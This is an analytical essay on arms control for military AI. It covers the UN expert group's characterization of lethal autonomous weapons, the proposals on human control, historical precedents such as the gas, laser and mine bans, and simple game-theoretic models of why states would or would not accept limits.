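# Arms control for military AI: why broad limits are hard and which narrower agreements are more negotiable

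## What arms control, confidence-building and norms each ask of states

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from planning repairs and sorting satellite images to guiding weapons and advising commanders. States have debated whether and how to limit it since 2014, mostly at United Nations meetings in Geneva and mostly in relation to weapons that find and attack targets on their own. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) judged a ban on all military uses "likely infeasible" because AI, unlike landmines or missiles, is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses. They thought limits on particular uses were possible under the right conditions. Whether a proposal is feasible therefore depends largely on which use it covers and what kind of commitment it requires.

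Governments are most concerned about four kinds of military AI use. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. For example, a soldier might launch a drone towards the front, where it finds a tank and dives on it. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, while a human formally decides. Such a system might process a night's drone video and give an officer a ranked list of buildings to strike. Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. AI software could read radar and satellite data and estimate whether missiles are on their way. In cyber operations, an AI model might search an enemy's air-defence network for flaws and write the code to exploit them.

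The same software can serve different military and civilian purposes. An image-recognition model that marks tanks on an officer's screen can also guide a munition to one, and a company may have originally built the model to count cars. Diplomats call technology with both civilian and military purposes dual-use.

### What counts as arms control

The broad sense of "arms control" comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In the passage that Michael Krepon reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they started from the observation that enemies also share interests. Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, keep down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the scope and violence of a war if one comes. Theorists of that period used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies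 that served such ends.

In early writing on the subject, arms control did not have to reduce armaments. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, treated safeguards against surprise attack as a way for enemies to improve their military postures together. Another early article, *The Future of Arms Control*, left open whether the level of armament would fall at all. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, goes further and says that states might agree to have more of certain weapons if the additions made a crisis less likely to end in war. Supporters of disarmament, by contrast, regard armaments as the major cause of conflict and want fewer of them, or none.

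Politicians and the press came to use the term much more strictly during the Cold War. According to Larsen, they expected a formal treaty, inspections to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Larsen thinks this is too strict. One counterexample in the same chapter is the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992, in which Washington and Moscow announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without signing a treaty.

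A workable definition of arms control, between the broad and strict ones, is agreed limits between states on the possession, deployment or use of weapons. These limits commit a state to give something up. The broad definition includes even a telephone line between two defence ministries. By that standard, states can clearly agree on arms control for AI, but their agreement wouldn't show whether any army would do without a weapon. The strict definition requires a treaty, so it leaves out real restraint that states have shown without one.

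What states give up depends on which stage of a weapon's life an agreement limits. Scharre and Lamberth distinguish several stages. Nonproliferation agreements deny states access to the underlying technology. Bans such as those on landmines and cluster munitions allow the technology but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Other treaties cap how many weapons a state may own. Rules of use restrict only what militaries may do with their weapons in war. A requirement that a human approve each attack is a rule of use, so a state could accept it and keep all its drones.

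### The softer instruments

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capability. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies the term to American and Chinese plans for a dialogue and an incident channel on AI. Lonergan does not call these plans arms control because they would leave innovation and the balance of AI power as they are, and because they lack enforcement and verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. The first reason is stronger, since all arms control involves a limit but some of it, such as the presidential initiatives, has no inspectors.

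In a political declaration, states publicly announce how they intend to behave, without binding themselves in law. A government can issue one alone or invite others to join, and can promise restraint in the same words as a treaty. If it later changes its mind, it will be embarrassed and may lose trust.

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is written into law. Governments cannot create one by signing a document, because norms grow out of practice and sometimes out of fear. Scharre and Lamberth recount that Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier caught with it. In their view, fear of reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war, while international disapproval does not. That is a reason to doubt that norms will protect people who cannot retaliate.

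A government worried about armed drones at sea, for example, could use any of these instruments. Suppose its concern is that a drone might attack a ship with people aboard without a human operator's approval.

| Form | What governments would do | What a navy gives up | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | Agree that no armed sea drone will attack a crewed ship without an operator's approval | Attacks by drones that have lost contact with their operators | In law if it is a treaty, otherwise politically | Inspectors, or each side's own intelligence services |
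| Confidence-building measure | Give notice of drone exercises and keep a line open for incidents | Some secrecy | No | Nobody formally, though a missing notice or an unanswered call is easy to spot |
| Political declaration | Announce that their own operators will approve every such attack | Room to change policy quietly | No | Nobody formally; other states and the press can compare words with conduct |
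| Norm | Come, over years of practice, to treat an unapproved attack as misconduct | The option of attacking without protest or reprisal | Only if practice becomes customary law | Other navies, after the event |

The differences matter most when an enemy jams the radio link. Under the treaty, a drone that has not yet received approval must break off, so jamming in effect switches it off. Under the confidence-building measure, it may attack, and the hotline helps the two governments work out afterwards what happened. The declaration and the norm would each call for the drone to turn back, but a captain who is losing a battle may decide otherwise. Scharre and Lamberth describe a similar problem with submarine warfare. States tried to limit it in the early twentieth century and at first held back in wartime, but they gradually abandoned that restraint because the rules were hard to follow in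 combat.

### Where states negotiate

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the forum with the clearest mandate on autonomous weapons. It is a 1980 UN framework treaty under which states negotiate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and their working group on autonomous weapons is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), in November 2026 the parties gave the group two more years to draft an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

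The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, on 29 October 2026 for a resolution calling on the CCW to advance to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it, and either can still block negotiations in the CCW, which decides by consensus.

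The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which began in The Hague in 2023, bring governments together with companies and researchers and produce non-binding documents. The five nuclear-weapon states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) hold their own meetings, where they can discuss nuclear risks without states that lack nuclear weapons. The United States and China also talk directly, and in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

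### Five tests for a tractable proposal

A proposal is tractable if the states whose consent matters could agree to terms that would change their current behaviour or commit them to it. Five tests help judge whether a proposal is tractable. Scharre and Lamberth's review of past attempts at arms control, from medieval efforts to suppress the crossbow to the ban on cluster munitions, directly supports the first four tests and partly supports the fifth.

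1. Can the parties define the object? Simple lines have held best, such as "no gas" or the ban on lasers that permanently blind. Vague ones invite each side to edge forward until use is general.

2. What military value would states give up? Scharre and Lamberth consider this the most important influence on whether states want a limit, and the two legal scholars on whose work they build, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, also put a weapon's effectiveness first or close to it. Most states have held back from using chemical weapons in war. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering, yet their military value has prevented worldwide nuclear disarmament, because they can decide a war. The laser ban cost little, since armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

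3. How much would the parties have to check? Some agreements need inspectors, while for others national intelligence services see enough. Checking also has a price of its own, because the openness that reassures a rival may show the rival where to strike.

4. How many states must agree, and which? The United States and the Soviet Union could settle a good deal between them because they held most of the relevant weapons. A cheap weapon that dozens of armies can build needs dozens of signatures. Numbers alone can mislead, though: Crootof points out that a ban lacking the states that make or use the weapon is hardly a success, however many others ratify it.

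5. Have the main states already said something compatible? Successful limits tend to build on earlier ones, as the cluster-munitions ban of 2008 probably did on the landmine ban of 1997. A public statement is a much weaker foundation than a treaty, but it spares a leader from having to reverse course in order to sign.

The fifth test is the easiest to pass on paper. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan). Two years later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions more generally. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent referred first to "any military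 decisions" and then to a "major military operation". The second phrase would exclude most of what an army does on an ordinary day. A compatible statement of this kind opens a conversation, but states then have to agree on what its terms cover, which is the first test, definition.

The tests' historical basis also has limits. Scharre and Lamberth drew their factors from the same cases the factors are meant to explain, and they say the factors apply to new technology only if the past is a useful guide. They also give weight to two things that are not separate tests. The first is how horrible a weapon seems, which affects how much military value states will sacrifice. The second is whether soldiers can comply in combat. This belongs with the second test, because a rule that makes a weapon useless in combat has the same effect on its owner as giving the weapon up.

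The sea drone treaty does badly on these tests. "A ship with people aboard" is clear enough, but "approval" could mean one click per target or one click for a whole stretch of sea. The drones would lose their usefulness under jamming, when navies may want it most. A drone that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that does not. Small navies and armed groups can build such craft too. Exercise notices and a hotline do far better because the navies involved already know what an exercise is, they need no inspectors, and two of them can begin without waiting for the rest.

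The tests measure what states would accept, so they don't show that the hotline is the better idea. States most readily accept limits that require them to give up little, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that many successful limits apply to weapons that were not very effective anyway. Judging an agreement's value means returning to aims like Schelling and Halperin's and asking how much less likely, costly or violent it would make war. Donald Brennan, another early theorist whom Krepon quotes, set a stricter standard, that arms control should remove more danger than the controls themselves introduce. A negotiable agreement can fail that standard. Two navies might readily agree to limit the drones that guard harbours, because neither values them much, but leave the drones that attack harbours alone. Each would then have more reason to strike first in a crisis. A measure that states can easily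 accept can also be worth a great deal, if one telephone call stops a collision from becoming a battle. A ban that fails all five tests today may still be the proposal that would save the most lives, which is why its supporters keep working to make it acceptable to states.

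## Defining what would be limited

The first problem with a general treaty on military AI is defining what it would limit. The parties must be able to identify and agree on what the treaty covers, but AI is a general-purpose technology that armies use in almost everything they do. A rule on "military AI" would therefore either cover all those uses, which no army would accept, or leave its coverage too unclear to apply.

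A treaty needs to limit something definite, but this can be an act or a purpose as well as a technology. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals except where a state intends them for permitted purposes, so a state may use chlorine to treat water but may not put it in shells.

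AI's generality is harder to dispute. In its 2026 yearbook, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls AI a "catch-all term" for techniques that let computers solve problems only human minds could solve before. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists deployed systems that contain AI, including uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines, and software that coordinates a battle.

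States can limit one use of a widespread technology without limiting the others. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, still lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Lawmakers can also regulate AI broadly by setting duties according to use, as the European Union did in its AI Act. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* calls the act the most comprehensive AI regulation to date but notes that it exempts defence and national security.

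The argument therefore rules out a single limit on all military AI, but not narrower ones. However, OpenAI has argued that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If AI follows that pattern, states could agree on every narrow rule now under discussion without limiting most of AI's military effect.

### Device, function or use

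A narrower rule can limit a device, such as a type of munition; a function, such as selecting and engaging targets, whatever machine performs it; or a use, such as attacking people, fighting in cities or launching nuclear weapons.

Rules about devices work badly for military AI because one device can do several jobs. *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (TechSpot, July 2026) reported that the US Marine Corps had chosen the Bullfrog, a robotic mount for a machine gun, for its defences against drones. The maker markets it for shooting down drones, but it can also track and target people. A ban on all robotic guns would take away a defence against drones, while a ban on robotic guns "for use against people" would not cover the Bullfrog if the parties relied on the maker's marketing.

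Function is a more stable basis for a definition. In *Target profiles*, Moyes (2020) divides it into three stages: sensors produce data, software analyses the data, and the system applies force if certain conditions hold, all without human engagement. That description fits a machine of any shape or level of sophistication. Similarly, the US military's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets rather than the weapon's sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

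A definition based on function puts a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea in the same class as a gun that targets people in a town. Rules about use can separate them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The Geneva talks now use both approaches, defining which systems the rules cover by their function and basing much of what the rules would forbid on how those systems are used.

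### The characterization, clause by clause

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon system. Delegations call the description a "characterization" because they did not want to fix a legal definition before anyone had negotiated a treaty. Its wording differs in several places from the running draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The international law scholar Aurel Sari analysed the new opening sentence in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

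| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of weapons and components "operating together" | Wider, since loose networks may count |
| The ability | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Little change |
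| The harm | Nothing in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" | Somewhat narrower |
| The human | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" | Less clear which interventions count |
| Targets set beforehand | Setting target parameters leaves the system in | Setting a category leaves it in, but choosing a specific target or group takes it out | Narrower |

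"Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated" because delegations interpreted the older term in different ways. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told them the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it. The old wording excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. Under the new wording, a network could count as a weapon system even if its sensors, software and launchers swap roles during a battle. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, so they might then have to review a sensor merely because it can send data to an autonomous weapon. Sari isn't sure anyone intended this.

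To meet the definition, a system must be able to identify, select and engage a target. "Identify" returned to the text in December, and some observers objected at an online consultation that it would narrow the coverage, as Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. If a person does the identifying and the machine does the rest, a government could argue that the weapon falls outside the definition. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats selection without a human as the core of the definition, which makes "identify" look like an extra requirement.

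The word "capable" matters most for weapons like the Bullfrog. Hours before the text was adopted, the chair stated for the record that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function determines whether the text covers it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. India had wanted the wording "designed to". Ireland and Mexico resisted wording about design because it would let systems escape coverage. Manufacturers do control what they write in their design documents.

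The words about loss of life came out of a long dispute over lethality. In the debate on 31 August, which the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes, South Korea proposed adding lethal force to the main sentence. Panama asked about civilians who lose a limb but survive. The compromise depends on the chair's reading that "capable" also applies to how the system engages its target, so the weapon must be able to kill, but a particular attack need not kill anyone. On that reading, few armed systems fall outside the definition, since most weapons that can destroy a vehicle can also kill its crew.

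### Five hard cases

A ship's automatic defence gun can detect an incoming missile, select it and fire faster than a sailor could react. The characterization covers the gun if it could also kill, for example by hitting a crewed aircraft, even if the crew set the target category beforehand and the navy bought the gun for defence. Having a sailor watch the screen with a stop button doesn't clearly exempt the gun either, because it can still complete the attack if the sailor does nothing. Czechia wanted to avoid this result, and its delegate warned against automatically including air and missile defences or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. The December text expressly allowed certain types of system to be excluded later, and defensive guns are an obvious candidate.

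Landmines are harder to classify. They fit Moyes's three stages, since a pressure plate senses weight, a threshold serves as the analysis and the charge explodes. But the plate cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, so its response is hard to describe as identification or selection. A simple mine therefore probably falls outside the definition, while a sea mine that responds to the engine noise of a class of warship probably falls inside it. States have little need to extend the definition to ordinary mines, which other treaties already cover.

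A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target to attack. Whether the characterization covers it depends on the order it receives. If an officer tells it to attack any tank within ten kilometres, it is covered, because the officer has named a category and the machine picks the tank. It is not covered if the officer marks one tank on the screen. The characterization also excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a grouping that the people behind the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. An officer could therefore point to one armoured column and let the munition choose a vehicle within it without the characterization applying.

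Several states wanted to close that gap. Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each one. Mexico wanted to delete "group of". Ireland, echoing Brazil and Pakistan, raised the problem of time, because an officer's judgement about a column gets less reliable the longer the munition flies. The same concern applies to weapons that lie dormant for long periods after someone has set their targets. The chair's draft of 31 August added a reference to the moment of engagement to address this concern.

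The next case is a drone whose pilot locks it onto a truck before jamming cuts the radio link, leaving software to follow the truck for the last kilometre. Because a human chose the specific target, the drone falls outside the characterization. This suits the United States, whose directive classes "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous. Some delegations feared that the exclusion made the characterization too narrow, and Germany showed sympathy for a Brazilian amendment that might have eased that worry.

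A small software change could bring the same drone back within the characterization. If it loses the truck behind a building and can pick another one, it has selected a target. The main sentence is about what a system can do, but the exclusion is about what people did before a particular attack, so one drone could fall outside the characterization on Monday and inside it on Tuesday with no change to its hardware. Governments could accept that in a rule about use, but it would make a rule about possession unworkable.

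A system that only recommends targets falls outside the characterization as long as a person decides on each attack. SIPRI reached that conclusion about an earlier rolling text, but noted that some participants think such software raises similar concerns and should be included in the talks. Australia told the GGE that the text was not meant to cover software that only supplies information to an autonomous weapon. The looser phrase "operating together" makes that boundary harder to maintain when the recommendation goes straight to a launcher. SIPRI (2025) suggests that states consider whether decision-support systems need a separate process. The characterization does not address the separate problem of whether the person who approves a recommendation exercises real judgement.

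### Why states can agree on "human control"

The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons, so that their use and effects comply with international law. Judgement means that a person assesses, for example, whether an attack would harm too many civilians for the military gain. Control means being able to anticipate, limit and stop what the weapon does. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount required varies with the circumstances. An automatic gun on a warship might need little supervision far from other traffic but would need much more beside a busy port.

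That adjective makes agreement possible. Every government accepts some human role, and each decides, at least at first, what a given context demands. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the references to human control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of use. Bangladesh wants human control to extend to the specific targets. Cameroon said that programming by a human does not by itself establish meaningful control at the moment force is used. All three governments can accept the phrase, although their positions would lead to quite different weapons.

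It also helped that the text was not a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, Portugal's delegate said on 3 September that this gave delegations "added room for flexibility", and France made much the same point.

The phrase gets its content from the measures listed under it. The December text asked states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system may carry out on its own. It also asked that commanders be able to shut the system down in time, and that the system not significantly change its mission without human involvement. An officer could put numbers on most of these, such as forty minutes, three square kilometres or two engagements. American policy already has similar limits. Scharre (2023) notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive added a geographic limit to an existing time limit. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must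 break off the engagement or request further input from its operator.

Specifying numbers would start the argument that the phrase lets negotiators avoid, and the underlying law is also unsettled. International humanitarian law requires an attack to be aimed at a specific military objective. SIPRI (2023) found that experts disagree on whether a class of targets is specific enough when a weapon works from a preprogrammed profile. If a class is specific enough, a commander can meet the requirement by loading a profile of a tank; otherwise, many autonomous weapons are unlawful in ordinary use.

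According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the September report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but pressure from Russia, the United States and others led to the removal of references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Engineers could test some of those properties. Without them, "control" passes the definition test on paper but gives weapons designers little guidance.

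### American and Chinese definitions

The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon broadly, as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The definition doesn't require that the weapon be lethal, learn or behave unpredictably. The directive separately describes weapons whose operators can watch and halt an attack, and weapons that hit only targets a person has chosen.

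China has defined the subject much more narrowly. Its 2018 position paper for the GGE listed five basic features: lethality, no human intervention throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon once it starts, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn that takes it beyond human expectations. In 2022 China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have features of this kind, from "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. A loitering munition that selects its own target but has an abort button is autonomous under the American definition but not under China's 2018 definition, because an operator can stop it.

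In 2018 China said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as weapons that cannot be stopped and that kill at random. No military wants such weapons, so the ban would have covered almost nothing. The American definition covers far more weapons, but the United States applies internal approval and testing rules to them and has not offered a ban. We can therefore learn little about a government's willingness to accept limits from its definition unless we also consider the rule attached to it.

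To narrow the gap, experts in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have jointly developed glossaries of AI terms. One of the chair's reasons for dropping "functionally integrated" in August was that such terms sound different in different languages. Glossaries are useful because they can reveal such problems before officials meet. But they can't resolve the two governments' substantive disagreement over whether an abort button makes a weapon acceptable, and they don't bind either government.

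### Waiting until the uses are clear

Governments may not yet want a definition, even a good one. In *The Opacity Trap* (2026), Canfil argues that states wait to govern a technology while its uses are unclear. A government that doesn't know what AI will be good for can't tell what it would give up by accepting a limit, or whether the limit would hurt its rivals more. But by the time the uses are clear, armies may have bought the systems, trained on them and come to depend on them.

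History partly supports Canfil's argument. OpenAI's examples include the marine chronometer, a clock invented for commercial navigation that later transformed naval warfare. An admiral asked to limit it at the start would not have known what was at stake. The GGE's text reflects the same uncertainty, since it allows states to revise the characterization later. But the text is also partial evidence against Canfil, because states did manage to describe a weapon whose uses were still changing. They did so in a non-binding document, by describing a function and keeping the description open to revision, and it is unclear whether they would do the same in a treaty.

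The main reply is that militaries absorb AI slowly enough for rules to keep up. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* observes that artificial general intelligence would have no military effect until someone connected it to hardware or infrastructure, and the same is true of any algorithm. An army must then gather data for the task and make the software withstand an enemy's interference. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an older survey of definitions, stresses that civilian systems generally aren't robust enough for this. On this view, diplomats have years between a laboratory demonstration and a weapon in service.

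The reply has two problems. First, militaries are trying to shorten those years. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, who warned in February 2026 of a growing gap between international dialogue and militaries' "accelerating efforts" to integrate AI. A SIPRI study listed among the events of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) examined how states are changing procurement for the same purpose. Second, the rules are slow to develop. Formal and informal talks took twelve years to produce a working description and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, and neither binds any state.

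The reply probably holds for warships and fighter aircraft, which take many years to build and certify. It is much weaker for cheap drones that armies already own in large numbers, because updating the guidance software may be enough to turn a weapon that a person aims into one that picks its own target.

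## Military value: what states would have to give up

Even when a government can define a weapon exactly, it must decide whether it can do without that weapon. Scharre and Lamberth divide the factors behind arms control into desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Horror here includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the power to upset a political order or destabilise a crisis. Feasibility depends on the factors discussed earlier, which are whether the weapon can be clearly defined, whether compliance can be checked and how many states must take part, and also on whether soldiers can obey the rule in combat. Limits succeed most often when they are both desirable and feasible.

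The framework revises two earlier lists. Watts named six properties that affect whether a weapon resists regulation: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military hospitals can treat its wounds, how much it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. Crootof studied only bans and added factors such as whether a weapon is the only way to achieve some end and which countries sign. Scharre and Lamberth merged the lists and reviewed more than forty attempts at control, beginning with ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, even if there were some violations. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference to its success.

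### Gas, lasers, mines and bombs

Four of their cases differ in useful ways. The ratings below are rough and follow their account.

| Case | Military value | Clarity of the rule | Ease of obeying it in war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas (1925) | Moderate | High | High, since stocks can stay in depots | Mostly held in the Second World War |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low, since armies may still dazzle | High | High, since nobody had fielded them | Held |
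| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Moderate, and higher for states that fear invasion | High, with exceptions in the definitions | High once a state has destroyed its stocks | Held among most members |
| Bombing of cities (1907–1939) | Low in hindsight | Low | Low, since crews often missed | Collapsed in 1940 |

The first ban on gas failed. An 1899 declaration covered only projectiles that released gas, so on 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers. Britain replied with chlorine a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells despite the declaration. Yet gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1% of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

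In 1925 states agreed to a simpler rule against any use of gas in war. The major powers still entered the Second World War with gas in their arsenals, but they hardly used it in battle, apart from Japan's attacks on China, which had no gas. Scharre and Lamberth think the main reason was that commanders had learned from experience that gas would bring retaliation without winning the war. Gas still had military value, since soldiers in masks breathe, see and shoot worse, and Britain planned to gas occupied ports if Germany invaded.

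States gave up much less under the laser ban, which covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Many militaries could build such lasers, but none has fielded one. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one.

States have tried two sets of rules for landmines. A 1980 CCW protocol allowed armies to lay them but required precautions, such as fences and signs near towns. Many armies ignored the protocol, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. A coalition of campaign groups then pressed for a total ban. Only 14 states supported one at a CCW conference in 1995, but two years later 122 signed the Mine Ban Treaty outside the CCW. Its members have since destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines.

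The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and Russian forces have laid anti-personnel mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty. They cited the threat from Russia and now thought they might need mines, even though the weapons were as cruel as before.

States also tried to keep aircraft from bombing cities. A 1907 rule protected "undefended" towns, and when war began in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany all accepted Franklin Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could strike back, and allowed only himself to order terror attacks there. But on 24 August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched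 the Blitz. The bombing killed tens of thousands of civilians without breaking either side's morale.

### How much the cases can prove

Bombs and gas in the Second World War come close to a controlled comparison. Britain and Germany had both weapons, feared both, and could retaliate with either, but they used only the bombs against each other. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to the rules themselves. A ban on gas was unambiguous and leaders could enforce it by keeping the gas in storage, whereas a rule to bomb only military targets depended on tired crews finding a factory in the dark. Low military value alone cannot explain the restraint on gas, because by their account city bombing was largely ineffective too.

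States had a ban on gas in both world wars, so comparing the wars isolates the effect of other changes. The main change was that states knew more about what gas could do, though they also had better protection against it. The mine rules of 1980 and 1997 are a less reliable comparison. The 1997 total ban looks much more successful than the 1980 restrictions on use, partly because the states most attached to mines stayed out of it.

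These comparisons show that armies have sometimes given up useful weapons and have sometimes used weapons despite the horror they caused. But the cases are not enough to estimate the odds that a new proposal will succeed. Scharre and Lamberth rate only six of the forty-odd attempts as outright failures, but their table leaves out all the weapons that nobody tried to limit. The low failure count is therefore compatible with their statement that arms control is the exception among states.

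The ratings are also matters of judgement. The table calls the Mine Ban Treaty "generally successful", while the text describes its effect on restraint as mixed. Military value is especially hard to rate fairly, because once armies have given up a weapon there is little new evidence of how useful it would be. Before 1939 British air planners believed that bombing would shatter civilian morale, so restraint would have seemed to them a much greater sacrifice than it does to us now.

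A larger body of evidence supports one part of the framework, the idea that states hold back because their rivals do. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of the work by Lamberth and Scharre, cites James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. When one side violated the laws, the other almost always responded in kind. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an enemy had cheated, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

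### Two illustrative games

If each state's choice depends on its rival's, the same diplomacy can be nearly hopeless for one weapon and nearly unnecessary for another. Two small games illustrate this with invented numbers. A higher number means an outcome a state prefers, and State A's result comes first in each cell.

Autonomous drones:

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
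| **A deploys** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by deploying. If B deploys, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by deploying. A does better by deploying in either case, and so does B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both deploy and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

The result follows from two assumptions about drones. A state must gain an advantage if it alone has them (4 rather than 3), and if its rival has them, it must do worse without them than with them (0 rather than 1). The sizes of these differences don't matter if the states choose only once.

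They matter if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose each holds back until the other cheats, and then deploys for good. A cheat gets 4 for one year and 1 a year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to next year compared with this one. Honesty pays if

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3. Most governments probably care about next year at least that much, so a limit could hold. But if the cheat enjoys its advantage for *k* years before the rival notices and responds, the condition becomes *dᵏ* ≥ 1/3. With *d* at 0.8, the limit survives a delay of four years but not five. Slow detection can therefore ruin an agreement that both sides want.

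Automatic nuclear launch:

| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **A automates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here A does better by holding back whatever B does. A gets 4 rather than 2 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B automates. These payoffs are based on the assumption that a launch system without a human decision endangers its owner, because a false alarm could start a war that destroys both countries. They are also based on the assumption that a second such system adds more danger than deterrence.

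A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders before they can order retaliation might reject those assumptions. The Soviet Union developed a partly automatic launch system. If the payoff for automating alone is 5 instead of 2, holding back is no longer always best. Each state would then prefer to be the only one with an automatic system and would have a reason to move first.

In the nuclear game with the original numbers, both states would keep humans in charge of launch without signing anything, so a pledge is easy to get and mostly offers reassurance. An enforceable drone agreement would change what both states do, but each has a reason to avoid it or cheat.

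### How much armies want autonomy

The case for autonomous drones is easiest to see in Ukraine. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so software that can finish an attack alone is valuable. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, lists fighting without communications, data processing and faster command decisions among the areas where autonomy has value.

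Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot disrupt and which keeps the pilot in control. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag or break, but it is a partial substitute for autonomy, much as dazzling lasers are for blinding ones, and a good substitute makes a limit easier to accept. The most immediate need in Ukraine is also quite narrow, since a drone can follow a truck its pilot has chosen without having to search for targets itself.

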